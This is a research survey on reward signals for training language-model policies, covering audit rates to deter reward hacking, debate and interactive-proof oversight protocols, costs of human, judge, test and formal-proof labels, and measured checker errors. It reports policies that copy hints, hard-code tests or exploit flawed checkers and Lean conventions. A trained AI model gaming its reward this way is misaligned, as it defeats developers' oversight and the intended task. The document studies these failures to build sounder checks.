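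A developer who could audit every possible hack would hardly need a checker that takes less work. Auditing only some hacks can be enough if making those rarer also makes the others rarer. Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to produce a twelve-digit answer by replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a wrong answer as a hint, with the correct last two digits, so copying the hint earned the full reward.

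The researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO on 320 responses. On test prompts, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. When they audited every accepted response and applied the correction, correctness reached 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter brought it to 95.2%, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. Training with a simpler correction, which skipped the step protecting the acceptance rate, was slower at first but ended with slightly higher correctness, 98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter. The audit labels seem to have mattered more than protecting the acceptance rate.

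This was a favourable test because there was one obvious kind of hack, the audits were always right, and hacks already made up 56% of accepted responses when reinforcement learning began. At that rate, four random audits have a 96% chance of finding at least one hack.

### The arithmetic of audits

Rarer hacks take more audits to find. Suppose 1% of accepted answers are hacks and an audit always recognises them. The chance that n random audits find no hack is 0.99^n, so a developer needs 299 audits to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one. If the hacked share is 0.1%, the developer needs 2,995. With 72 audits and a 1% share, the developer would see no hack about half of the time.

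The 299 audits are enough whether the policy has produced ten thousand answers or ten million, so the share of answers that needs auditing shrinks as training runs grow. But the audits only show that there is a problem, and the developer has to repeat them as the policy changes.

Removing the incentive to hack costs more. Suppose an honest attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability h and otherwise 0. A hack earns 1 if nobody audits it and −P if somebody does, so P is the fine. With an audit rate of a, the hack earns on average

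(1 − a) · 1 − a · P = 1 − a(1 + P)

Hacking stops paying when this is less than h, which happens once

a > (1 − h) / (1 + P)

On a hard task where honest attempts succeed 20% of the time (h = 0.2), a fine of 1 requires auditing more than 40% of accepted answers. A fine of 9 lowers this threshold to 8%, which is still about 20,000 audits in a run with 256,000 accepted answers. On an easier task where honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, the threshold with a fine of 1 is only 5%.

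Under the formula, raising the fine lowers the required audit rate without limit, and a fine of 99 would bring the rate for the hard task down to 0.8%. A person might be deterred by a fine that has never been imposed, but a policy changes only in response to rewards it has actually received. At an audit rate of 0.8%, there is a 94% chance that none of the hacks in a group of eight is audited.

GRPO also cancels much of the fine, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains one fined hack, one honest success and six honest failures. With a fine of 9, the hack's advantage is −2.63, the success's is 0.66 and each failure's is 0.33, while a fine of 99 gives −2.65, 0.40 and 0.37. The larger fine barely lowers the hack's advantage, but it shrinks the gap between success and failure from 0.33 to 0.03, so the policy learns less about how to do the task.

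Other algorithms do not rescale rewards in this way, but they still face noise. In their correction, Moya and colleagues multiply each audited hack by one over the audit probability, which works much like a fine that rises as audits become rarer. They warn that large multipliers make the estimates noisy, and that a single update may then fail to reduce hacking.

### Answers that come with evidence

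Audits take a lot of effort partly because the auditor has to work out independently whether an answer is right. For some questions, the policy can do most of that work. Suppose it has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding them by hand takes a while, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. A wrong pair fails this check however much training the policy has had. Factoring a thousand-digit number may be infeasible, but a computer can still multiply two proposed factors in a fraction of a second.

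NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Formal proofs are similar in that the time Lean's kernel takes to check a proof depends on the proof itself, not on how long the policy searched for it. This check takes little compute, and it is also unexploitable if the kernel has no bugs and the statement being proved is the right one.

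A proof can be so long that just reading it takes a lot of computation. Interactive proofs address this by replacing the written proof with questions. A powerful, untrusted prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier asks it questions chosen partly at random. The protocol is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound if no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a small probability. Soundness is a very strong form of unexploitability because it covers every possible strategy, including any that training might discover.

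*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarises the main results. A verifier limited to polynomial time can check any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory, even one that runs for an exponential time. For any problem in NP, a prover can encode a solution so that a verifier who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of noticing if the solution is false. Repeating the test can make the risk of missing a false solution arbitrarily small.

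These theorems assume that the claim has an exact mathematical definition. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, they also assume that the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, which a tired human rater does not do.

### When some steps need human judgement

The fairness of a contract clause has no mathematical definition, so theorists represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The central theorems about interactive proofs no longer hold when the computation includes an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain why in *How to Avoid Debate*. If a contract is acceptable only when all of its thousand clauses are, a false answer about one clause changes the result, and a verifier facing one untrusted prover may have to check them all.

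One way around this is to add a second prover. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI models should debate in front of a human judge. In the simplest version of the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2023, the first model writes out every step of its reasoning, the second disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues counted the bits a judge must read. For a computation made of s elementary logical operations, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough, which is about 23 bits for a million operations. Most of these bits give the location of the disputed step.

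A constant number of human judgments can still be a large number. The 2023 protocol has a second version for questions on which people disagree. For example, one model might exclude a study from a review and claim that three quarters of raters would call it flawed. If the other model objects, raters vote, and the first model wins if the result is close enough to its claim. The number of ratings depends on K, which measures how much small changes in human opinion can affect the final answer. Even for K = 1, the published constants require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A tighter analysis could presumably reduce this greatly.

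Debate also requires that the honest model can find the false step. A dishonest model can sometimes break an easy question into parts so difficult that its opponent knows there is an error but can't locate it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has come up in experiments as well as in theory. The 2023 protocol avoids it by requiring the first model to write out a complete argument that people could have checked in full, but many hard problems may have no such argument.

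*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different solution, in which the second model only has to estimate the probability that each part is true, and the first has to show that some estimate is wrong. This works for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of the parts change slightly. To protect against false claims, the protocol also rejects correct arguments that have no stable version. Three of the authors later found and corrected an error in the definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem of an earlier version.

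*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much stability reduces the checking needed. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a question are correct and support it. Suppose the first model lists two thirds of the papers as meeting that condition. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers meet it, so at least a quarter of the listed entries are false, and checking 11 at random gives at least a 95% chance of finding a false one. If the model instead lists 50 of 99 papers, a single false entry could change the answer, so the opponent has to check all 50.

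Li and colleagues describe this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 for the two-thirds majority. If each paper's correctness depends on further claims, down through d levels, a random path to the bottom has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of finding an error. With three levels and 99 claims beneath each claim, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 random paths give a 95% chance of finding an error among some 970,000 claims. They also proved that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d questions to find a flaw, so no such protocol can do much better. In their protocol, a model loses if its opponent shows that the model's argument is too sensitive.

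The reduction has the same explanation as the difference between 4 audits and 299. An argument that still holds despite a few mistakes can only be wrong if it contains many, and common errors take few checks to find. Chen and colleagues use this to remove the second model, because they doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth. If the result of a computation stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change, the number of questions the verifier needs grows roughly as 1/ε. For ε = 1%, that is on the order of a hundred questions, before factors that depend on the protocol.

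All of these protocols treat the human answers as the truth, apart from random disagreement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list consistent human errors on some questions as an open problem. Such errors would lead training to favour debaters that steer the argument towards those questions, making the reward exploitable again.

### Rice's theorem

*The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem to support its view that verification moves further out of reach as policies get stronger. The theorem implies, for example, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it correctly removes duplicates from every list. Suppose such an algorithm existed. Take any program M and write a function that runs M, ignores the result and then removes the duplicates from a list. This function is correct exactly when M stops. The algorithm could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing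 proved impossible in 1936.

A developer can avoid these problems by accepting only programs that come with a proof of correctness. The function that runs M first would be rejected unless the policy could prove that M stops, but the policy can leave M out and write a function that is easy to prove correct. For some contrived specifications, a correct program exists but no proof of its correctness does, so the developer would reject a correct program.

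Under Rice's theorem, arbitrary programs are also just as undecidable when a weak policy writes them as when a strong one does. If the developer requires proofs, a stronger policy may even help, since it can prove more while the kernel's rules stay the same.

For a formal claim with a proof of manageable length, then, a check can provably take little work and still be unexploitable. The remaining difficulty is faithfulness, because these results, like Rice's theorem, assume that somebody has already defined the property exactly. Finding and correcting a wrong definition should also count as part of the work a reward signal requires.

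## Accounts of what a label costs from each source

Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at about $1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and the cost of one AI preference at less than a cent. He also notes that human labour costs about the same from year to year while models get better and cheaper, so the gap should widen.

### People and judges

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid far less for human labels. They collected comments from the TikTok accounts of German political parties to find out which were hostile to immigrants. Six raters from the crowdwork platform Prolific labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about 0.1 cents each.

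Even the bottom of Lambert's range is twelve times the TikTok price. Most of the difference probably comes from how long each label takes. The TikTok raters earned £9 an hour, which came to about $16 with the platform's fee. Three or six people judged some of the comments, so the raters made 8,150 judgements in all. These took 26 paid hours, or about 11 seconds each. The typical comment in the collection was 14 words long, and the raters answered at most two yes-or-no questions about each comment.

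A rater who gives a preference has to read a prompt and two responses. If each response has 300 words and the rater reads 240 words a minute, reading both responses takes two and a half minutes, which costs about 67 cents at $16 an hour. Thinking about the choice could easily raise the cost to $1. At the same rate, $10 pays for about 37 minutes of work, but experts charge more. If a mathematician charges $100 an hour (an assumed rate) and needs half an hour to check a solution, the label costs $50.

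In the TikTok study, Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise hostile comments. Those trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, and the GPT-5.2 labels cost less than a tenth as much. The advantage disappeared when GPT-5.2 answered a single overall question instead of the same two questions as the raters. The researchers still needed people to label 1,200 comments as a gold standard for comparing the classifiers. Those comments took more than half of the human judgements, which the $28 doesn't include.

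A judge's price depends heavily on the model. Lambert's example is GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and the best newer models can cost more than a cent per verdict. Forkast, a news site, gives these prices for three models of 2026, per million tokens:

- Anthropic's Fable 5: $10 for input and $50 for output
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: $5 and $30
- DeepSeek V4-Flash: $0.14 and $0.28

A judge that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 costs 4.5 cents per verdict with Fable 5, 2.5 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.04 cents with V4-Flash. A training run that needs 256,000 scores would then cost about $11,500 with Fable 5 or $108 with V4-Flash. Human raters at $1 per score would cost $256,000. A judge costs little to set up if one grading prompt serves for every task, but Lambert notes that developers usually generate a separate rubric for each task prompt and that the cost adds up. Scoring a ten-point rubric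 one point at a time may also raise the running cost by up to ten times.

### Reward models

A developer who trains a reward model pays for labels once and then reuses them. At Lambert's prices, 50,000 comparisons cost $50,000 or more from people and less than $500 from an AI model. The trained reward model outputs a single number, so the developer pays only for the input text. At V4-Flash's input price, scoring 2,000 tokens would cost about 0.03 cents.

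Training also costs money, and a cheaper recipe may give a less robust model. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models to pick the correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. The full recipe used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own latest attempts. For a model with 14 billion parameters, a recipe that skipped this step performed about as well overall and cost 5.2 times less. The researchers recommend the full recipe only to developers who need the best performance on programs that come from stronger models or have been altered to mislead the checker. But a reward model faces much the same conditions when the policy improves and learns to exploit it, so the cheaper recipe may save money but produce a reward model that is easier to game.

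### Tests and training environments

Running a test for one minute on one processor core costs less than a tenth of a cent, assuming a core costs 5 cents an hour. The expensive part is building the task and, for many tasks, the environment the policy works in, such as a copy of a website.

Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain of the research institute Epoch AI asked 18 people at AI developers and environment companies about prices. Most of the prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, though especially complex software tasks could cost $20,000. Environments cost extra. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported about $20,000 for a website replica, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack. One environment can serve hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 copy that serves 300 adds $1,000 per task. A developer who wants exclusive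 use pays four to five times as much.

The cost per label depends on how often a developer can use the task. If the policy attempts a task 64 times in each of five training runs, the developer gets 320 labels, and a task price of $200 to $2,000 comes to $0.63 to $6.25 per label. By this count, a label from a purpose-built test costs about as much as a human preference. More attempts would lower the figure, but a task eventually stops being useful. Interviewees wanted tasks that the policy solves at least 2–3% of the time, and one said a developer might discard a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%. Tests from public code repositories, like many of the Qwen Team's, should cost less because programmers have already written them.

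Generating attempts at a task may cost more than the task itself. Barber and Denain quote an estimate of $2,400 in compute per task from Mechanize, a company that sells environments. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that an attempt of about 100,000 tokens costs $1.50 at the price of xAI's Grok 4, $15 per million output tokens. It forecasts that the cost per attempt will rise fivefold within a year, to $7.50, at which point 320 attempts would cost $2,400. Mechanize has an interest in persuading developers that good tasks are worth their price, and its figure depends on a forecast, but the prices and token counts are plausible.

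Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Formal proofs

Most of the work in a formal check is writing the proof, and AI has greatly reduced that work. Han Yangmei (2026), in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, reported that 15 people took six years to formalise the odd-order theorem, a result about finite groups. A team led from Tsinghua University used AI to formalise it and three other theorems in about seven months of 2026.

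Later that year, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running its Claude model, with occasional instructions from one researcher, wrote the proof in 11 days, starting on 7 August according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and produced about six billion output tokens. Anthropic did not give a price, but The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculated that the tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. That is about $10 per intermediate theorem.

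The Next Web compares this with the £1 million that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard received for five years of work on the same theorem. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much cheaper the agents were. Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that he has been formalising a more modern proof. His grant also pays for contributions to Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and for a document that helps people explore the proof. The $300,000 covers only output tokens, not the text the agents read or the work of building the software that coordinated them. Earlier attempts without that software had failed. However, Anthropic's own computing presumably costs it less than the list price.

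The second large project involved more people. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), names 31 contributors. If all of them had worked all 24 days, they would have spent about two person-years on the proof, plus any preparation.

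Both projects formalised proofs that people had already found. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It said each problem cost under $2,000 in tokens but, as Willison (2026) points out, did not say how much it had spent on problems it failed to solve.

In training, the policy writes the proof, so these costs are part of generating the attempt, and the developer pays separately to check it. Checking is usually cheap, but a huge proof can be slow to check. Buzzard found that the Fermat proof takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib on a 96-core machine.

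The developer also has to pay for the statement. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and was already in Mathlib, so the project got its specification almost for free. A request for software usually comes without a formal statement. If a specialist on $100 an hour needs an hour to write one, it costs $100, half the price of a cheap test-based task, and can then be used to score any number of attempts. A model can write the statement for less money, but the result may be less faithful. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them. Its precision was 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

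The following table puts the five sources side by side. The figures are for different tasks, so small differences mean little.

| Reward source | Set-up cost | Cost per label | Date and origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | Instructions, recruitment and training | 8.3 cents for a short comment; $1 to over $10 for a preference | 2026: Hakimi and colleagues; Lambert |
| Judge | A prompt, or a rubric for each task | 0.1 cents for a short comment; 0.04 to 4.5 cents for a longer response | 2026: Hakimi and colleagues; calculated from prices in Forkast |
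| Reward model | $50,000 or more for 50,000 human comparisons, plus training | About 0.03 cents | 2026: calculated from prices in Lambert and Forkast |
| Tests | $200 to $2,000 per task; $20,000 to $300,000 for a website or product replica | Under 0.1 cents to run; 63 cents to $6.25 with the task's price spread over 320 attempts | Around January 2026: Barber and Denain; running cost assumes 5 cents per core-hour |
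| Formal check | About $100 per statement | Little for the check; about $10 for each theorem the policy proves | September 2026: calculated by The Next Web from token counts in Anthropic; the statement's price is an assumption |

### How errors change the price

A cheap label may be a bad bargain if it is often wrong. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two kinds of response is more often correct. If the checker's errors are random, the difference between their average rewards shrinks to J times the true difference, where J is one minus the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Averaging over n labels reduces the noise in proportion to √n. The developer therefore needs about

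1/J²

times as many labels to see the difference as clearly as with a perfect checker.

Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker, which compares the final answer with an answer key, accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Its J is 0.896, so it needs about 1.25 times as many labels as an error-free checker. A language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Its J is 0.502, so it needs about 4 times as many labels as an error-free checker.

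These factors assume that individual rewards vary about as much as they would with a perfect checker, which is true when roughly half of the answers are right. False positives do more damage on hard problems. If only 10 answers in 100 are right, the language model accepts about 8 of them along with 30 wrong ones. With the extra variation included, the factor is about 10 for the language model but only about 1.1 for the rules.

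The extra labels also cost more than the checker's price alone, because getting more information requires new attempts from the policy. A rule-based checker will give the same verdict for the same answer, and a language model often will too. Suppose an attempt costs $1.50 to generate and one cent to check with a language model. With a factor of 4, the developer spends about $6.04 to learn as much as from one perfect label. A checker with a factor of 1.25 would cost less overall even at $3.30 per verdict.

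The 1/J² correction does not apply to exploitable errors. The three visible tests had a J of 0.99 before training, so the correction suggests that 2% more labels would be enough. But once the policy learns to hard-code, each additional label reinforces the hard-coding. Even the two MATH-500 factors are only estimates of what would happen in training, because a policy may learn the format that the rules accept or discover what makes the language model accept a wrong answer.

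Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences have high noise and low bias, while AI preferences have low noise and high bias. If he is right, collecting repeated judgments improves human labels more than AI labels. A developer can reduce noise by paying several people to judge the same response, as Hakimi and colleagues did for their gold standard, but buying more verdicts from a judge with a consistent bias does not remove the bias.

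### The missing cost of repairs

Most of these accounts leave out the cost of finding and fixing flaws. Hakimi and colleagues exclude the cost of designing the labelling task. Their first design asked raters one overall question, but the raters agreed only slightly more often than chance, so the researchers replaced that question with two others. They then gave GPT-5.2 the instructions they had developed through this work with people.

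The price of an environment may cover some repairs, but the buyer cannot tell how many. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important sign of quality. One founder of an environment company said checking for it takes "many many iterations". A researcher complained about the many buggy website copies on the market, which are useless for training even when they are cheap.

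Known flaws can be cheap to repair. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that fixed nine of eleven hackable programming tasks for $3.60 in total. They also cite a checker that uses a language model as well as fixed rules, which increased training time by about a quarter. Neither figure includes the search for unnoticed flaws.

Formal projects have such costs too. Axiom's team had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published proofs. After Anthropic released the Fermat proof, Buzzard compiled it himself, ran a standard checking tool and looked for signs that the agents had exploited a bug in Lean. An AI agent picked out about 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, and he found nothing suspicious when he read them. The $300,000 doesn't include any of this work.

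For a policy in training, the cost of audits gives a rough idea of the missing amount. If 1% of accepted answers are hacks, 299 audits will probably reveal one. Those audits cost about $3,000 at $10 each, or $15,000 if each takes $50 of an expert's time. Removing the incentive to hack on a hard task, with a fine of 9, takes roughly 20,000 audits, which cost $200,000 at $10 each. That is about 17 times the cost of 256,000 verdicts from Fable 5.

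## Studies of agreement with intent on ordinary outputs

The error rates behind those prices come from studies that compare a reward source's verdicts with more trusted ones. Researchers collect outputs that nobody wrote to fool the source, get both verdicts on each output, and count how often the two agree. This is the most direct way to measure faithfulness.

These studies usually report precision, the share of accepted outputs that are right, and recall, the share of right outputs that the source accepts. Recall is one minus the false negative rate. Precision depends on the false positive rate, but also on the share of all outputs that are right. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a precision of 90% if half of the answers are right. If only one answer in ten is right, it accepts as many wrong answers as right ones, so its precision is 50%.

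Gold standards also contain errors, and wherever they do, a perfect checker appears to make a mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of verdicts on individual steps of math solutions.

### How far people agree

For open-ended tasks, the gold standard is usually human judgement, and people disagree. Researchers measure their agreement with kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

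kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Complete agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, used a language model to turn people's written comments on chatbot responses into yes-or-no criteria, such as "code readability: no". To check the results, three volunteers each read 126 comments and judged whether the criterion and its yes-or-no answer matched the comment. Their kappa was 0.447, which researchers usually call moderate agreement, even though they only had to compare a short label with a paragraph.

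A kappa of this size limits what an agreement study can show. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common and raters make independent mistakes at the same rate. A kappa of 0.447 then means that two raters agree 72% of the time and that each is right 83% of the time. A perfect reward source would match a single rater on only 83% of outputs, and the majority of three raters on 93%. To do consistently better than that, a source would have to share the raters' mistakes. (The volunteers' raw agreement was probably above 72%, because most of the criteria did match the comments, so "yes" was the more common verdict.)

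Agreement depends heavily on the question raters are asked. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with two human raters on whether 1,000 answers matched an answer key, and found a kappa of 0.93. In Hakimi and colleagues' first design, the raters of TikTok comments agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

A similar pattern appears in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), which classified 26 works on AI systems that carry out research. A second reader agreed with the first less often on how autonomous a system was, or how its developers had checked that its results were new, than on which code and data the developers had released.

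People also notice different things. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, up to three people commented on each response. The researchers kept a criterion only if all the other commenters had mentioned something similar, which reduced 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000. The discarded criteria did not necessarily conflict, since one person may have written about accuracy and another about tone. But a reward source that matches one person's criteria may look wrong to the other.

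The person who made a request should know best what it meant, but that person rarely gives a verdict. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team collected conversations between software engineers and a coding assistant and had a language model classify each reply as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous work. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Some of the negative replies may be unfair, because a user can reject work that followed the instructions exactly. The team therefore recorded separately whether each evaluation was fair, but this second judgement has errors of its own.

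### Answer checkers

The intended verdict is usually clear in mathematics, so errors are easier to count. Huang and colleagues tested three answer checkers commonly used in training. They took 1,000 questions from each of four collections of math problems, sampled responses from several models, and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the gold standard. The table gives each checker's recall on responses from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The last column is for WebInstruct-Verified, which covers science and other subjects such as finance.

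| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The checkers' precision was at least 0.99 on mathematics and 0.98 on WebInstruct-Verified, so an accepted answer was almost certainly right. Average recall was 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics but only 0.35 to 0.58 on WebInstruct-Verified, where right answers take more varied forms. On one math question, a checker rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4, the same angle. A checker may also fail to recognise that "180 minutes" equals "3 hours".

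Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. This is compatible with a recall of 0.9. If 860 of 1,000 answers are right, and a checker rejects a tenth of the right ones and all of the wrong ones, it rejects 86 right answers and 140 wrong ones, so 38% of its rejections are mistakes.

The same math library can give very different results depending on its settings. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so every rejection is a false negative and nobody has to judge individual cases. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest rates, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from one library under two settings, and those settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites.

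That library is the Hugging Face checker in the table, whose recall on real math responses was between 0.88 and 0.95. Xin's rates are lower because they count each kind of rewrite equally, even though a model may rarely produce some of them, such as a line break inside its answer. The rates are therefore better evidence of the kinds of failure than of their frequency in practice. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under the library's default setting. A developer can fix most of these failures with a few lines of code, so they are not evidence of a lasting tradeoff.

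Xin also found an unusual false positive in one of the four checkers, which accepts a number if it differs from the reference by at most one part in ten thousand, presumably to allow for rounding. Among test answers that were off by one, it therefore accepted none when the reference was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more. The average false positive rate on these answers, 16.0%, doesn't show that the error depends entirely on the size of the number.

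A checker can match 45° to π/4 only if it uses the fact that the question is about an angle. Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model recheck answers that the Hugging Face checker had rejected. With small models, this raised recall by about three percentage points and kept precision at roughly 95% or higher. But the rejected answers are much harder to judge than the full set. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model, had an average precision of 0.98 when it judged every math response, but most of that apparent accuracy came from cases that fixed rules could have settled. Its average precision was only 0.66 on the responses that the checker had not already accepted.

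### Tests

A test suite may accept a wrong program because no test covers the mistake. Writing many more tests can expose such errors. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' measured success rates by as much as 29%. For MBPP, another set of short problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the extended suite was too strict in the other cases.

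Tests from real software projects are often too strict because they were written for one particular solution. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which coding agents build new versions of existing software from a written description. In 25 of its 98 graded milestones, at least one test depended on a name or file path that the description did not mention and an agent could not infer. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. The hidden names probably caused much of this difference. When Ding removed a single one from the reference solution, the tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

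An agent that has seen the original code has an advantage on these tests, because it may remember the names. But removing the affected tests did not change the order of the leaderboard much, so a benchmark can rank agents reasonably well while rejecting a lot of good work. Ding also checked four other benchmarks. Where the task descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, at least a third of tasks had hidden requirements. Almost none did where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. Better agreement is therefore possible, but the extra work makes a benchmark more expensive to build.

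Screening does not always succeed, as the history of SWE-bench shows. In this family of benchmarks, agents try to fix real problems in public code repositories. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove impossible tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped the benchmark because some tests were too narrow or too wide and models had seen some of the material in training (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. Less than five months later, after agents and people had reviewed the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of them were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 2026).

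Automatic screening helps, but it also makes errors. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes a judge that explores a task's code and tests to decide whether the tests match the request. When the judge also had the original programmer's fix, it recognised 87% of the tasks that people had labelled as well matched. People had labelled about a quarter of the tasks it approved as not well matched. The percentages are consistent with a benchmark containing only 47 well-matched tasks, so small differences between versions of the judge mean little.

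Language models can also write the tests, but those tests are hard to trust. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a model wrote new tests to repair faulty tasks. In 61.9% of cases, the tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

A check that accepts the reference solution can still miss serious errors. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a post from the data company Scale AI, describes 603 checks that coding models wrote for office tasks such as spreadsheets and financial memos. All 603 gave the reference answer full marks, as would a check that accepted everything. For 38 of the tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the document to a wrong one. The score stayed perfect in 25 cases. In the other 13 it fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because one wrong item hardly affects a weighted average of many. A human reader would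 probably have considered the document useless. Scale AI sells this kind of checking, but the experiment is simple enough for others to repeat.

A maintainer might refuse to merge a change that passes its tests, because maintainers also care about things that no test covers. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious security flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Few patches met this standard. Some added fragile code that satisfied the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place, and others changed the program's behaviour in subtle ways. The researchers chose difficult flaws and sometimes gave the models wrong or incomplete information, so the success rate for everyday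 changes should be higher.

### Formal statements

A sound proof checker can certify the wrong statement because it checks the proof only against a formal statement, not against the original request in words. Errors in translating the request into that statement can make the task easier, harder or impossible.

Some errors come from Lean's conventions. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, it returns 0. Suppose a translator is given the claim that a company's profit, revenue minus cost, is never negative. If it declares both amounts as natural numbers, the claim becomes trivially true, and a policy could earn full reward with a one-line proof. The same convention can make a true claim false. In ordinary arithmetic, a − b + b always equals a, but in Lean's natural numbers 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3, so no policy could earn a reward for proving that rule.

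A translator can also write assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem can be proved without solving the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this fault in an early version of CombiBench, a set of problems about counting and arranging objects.

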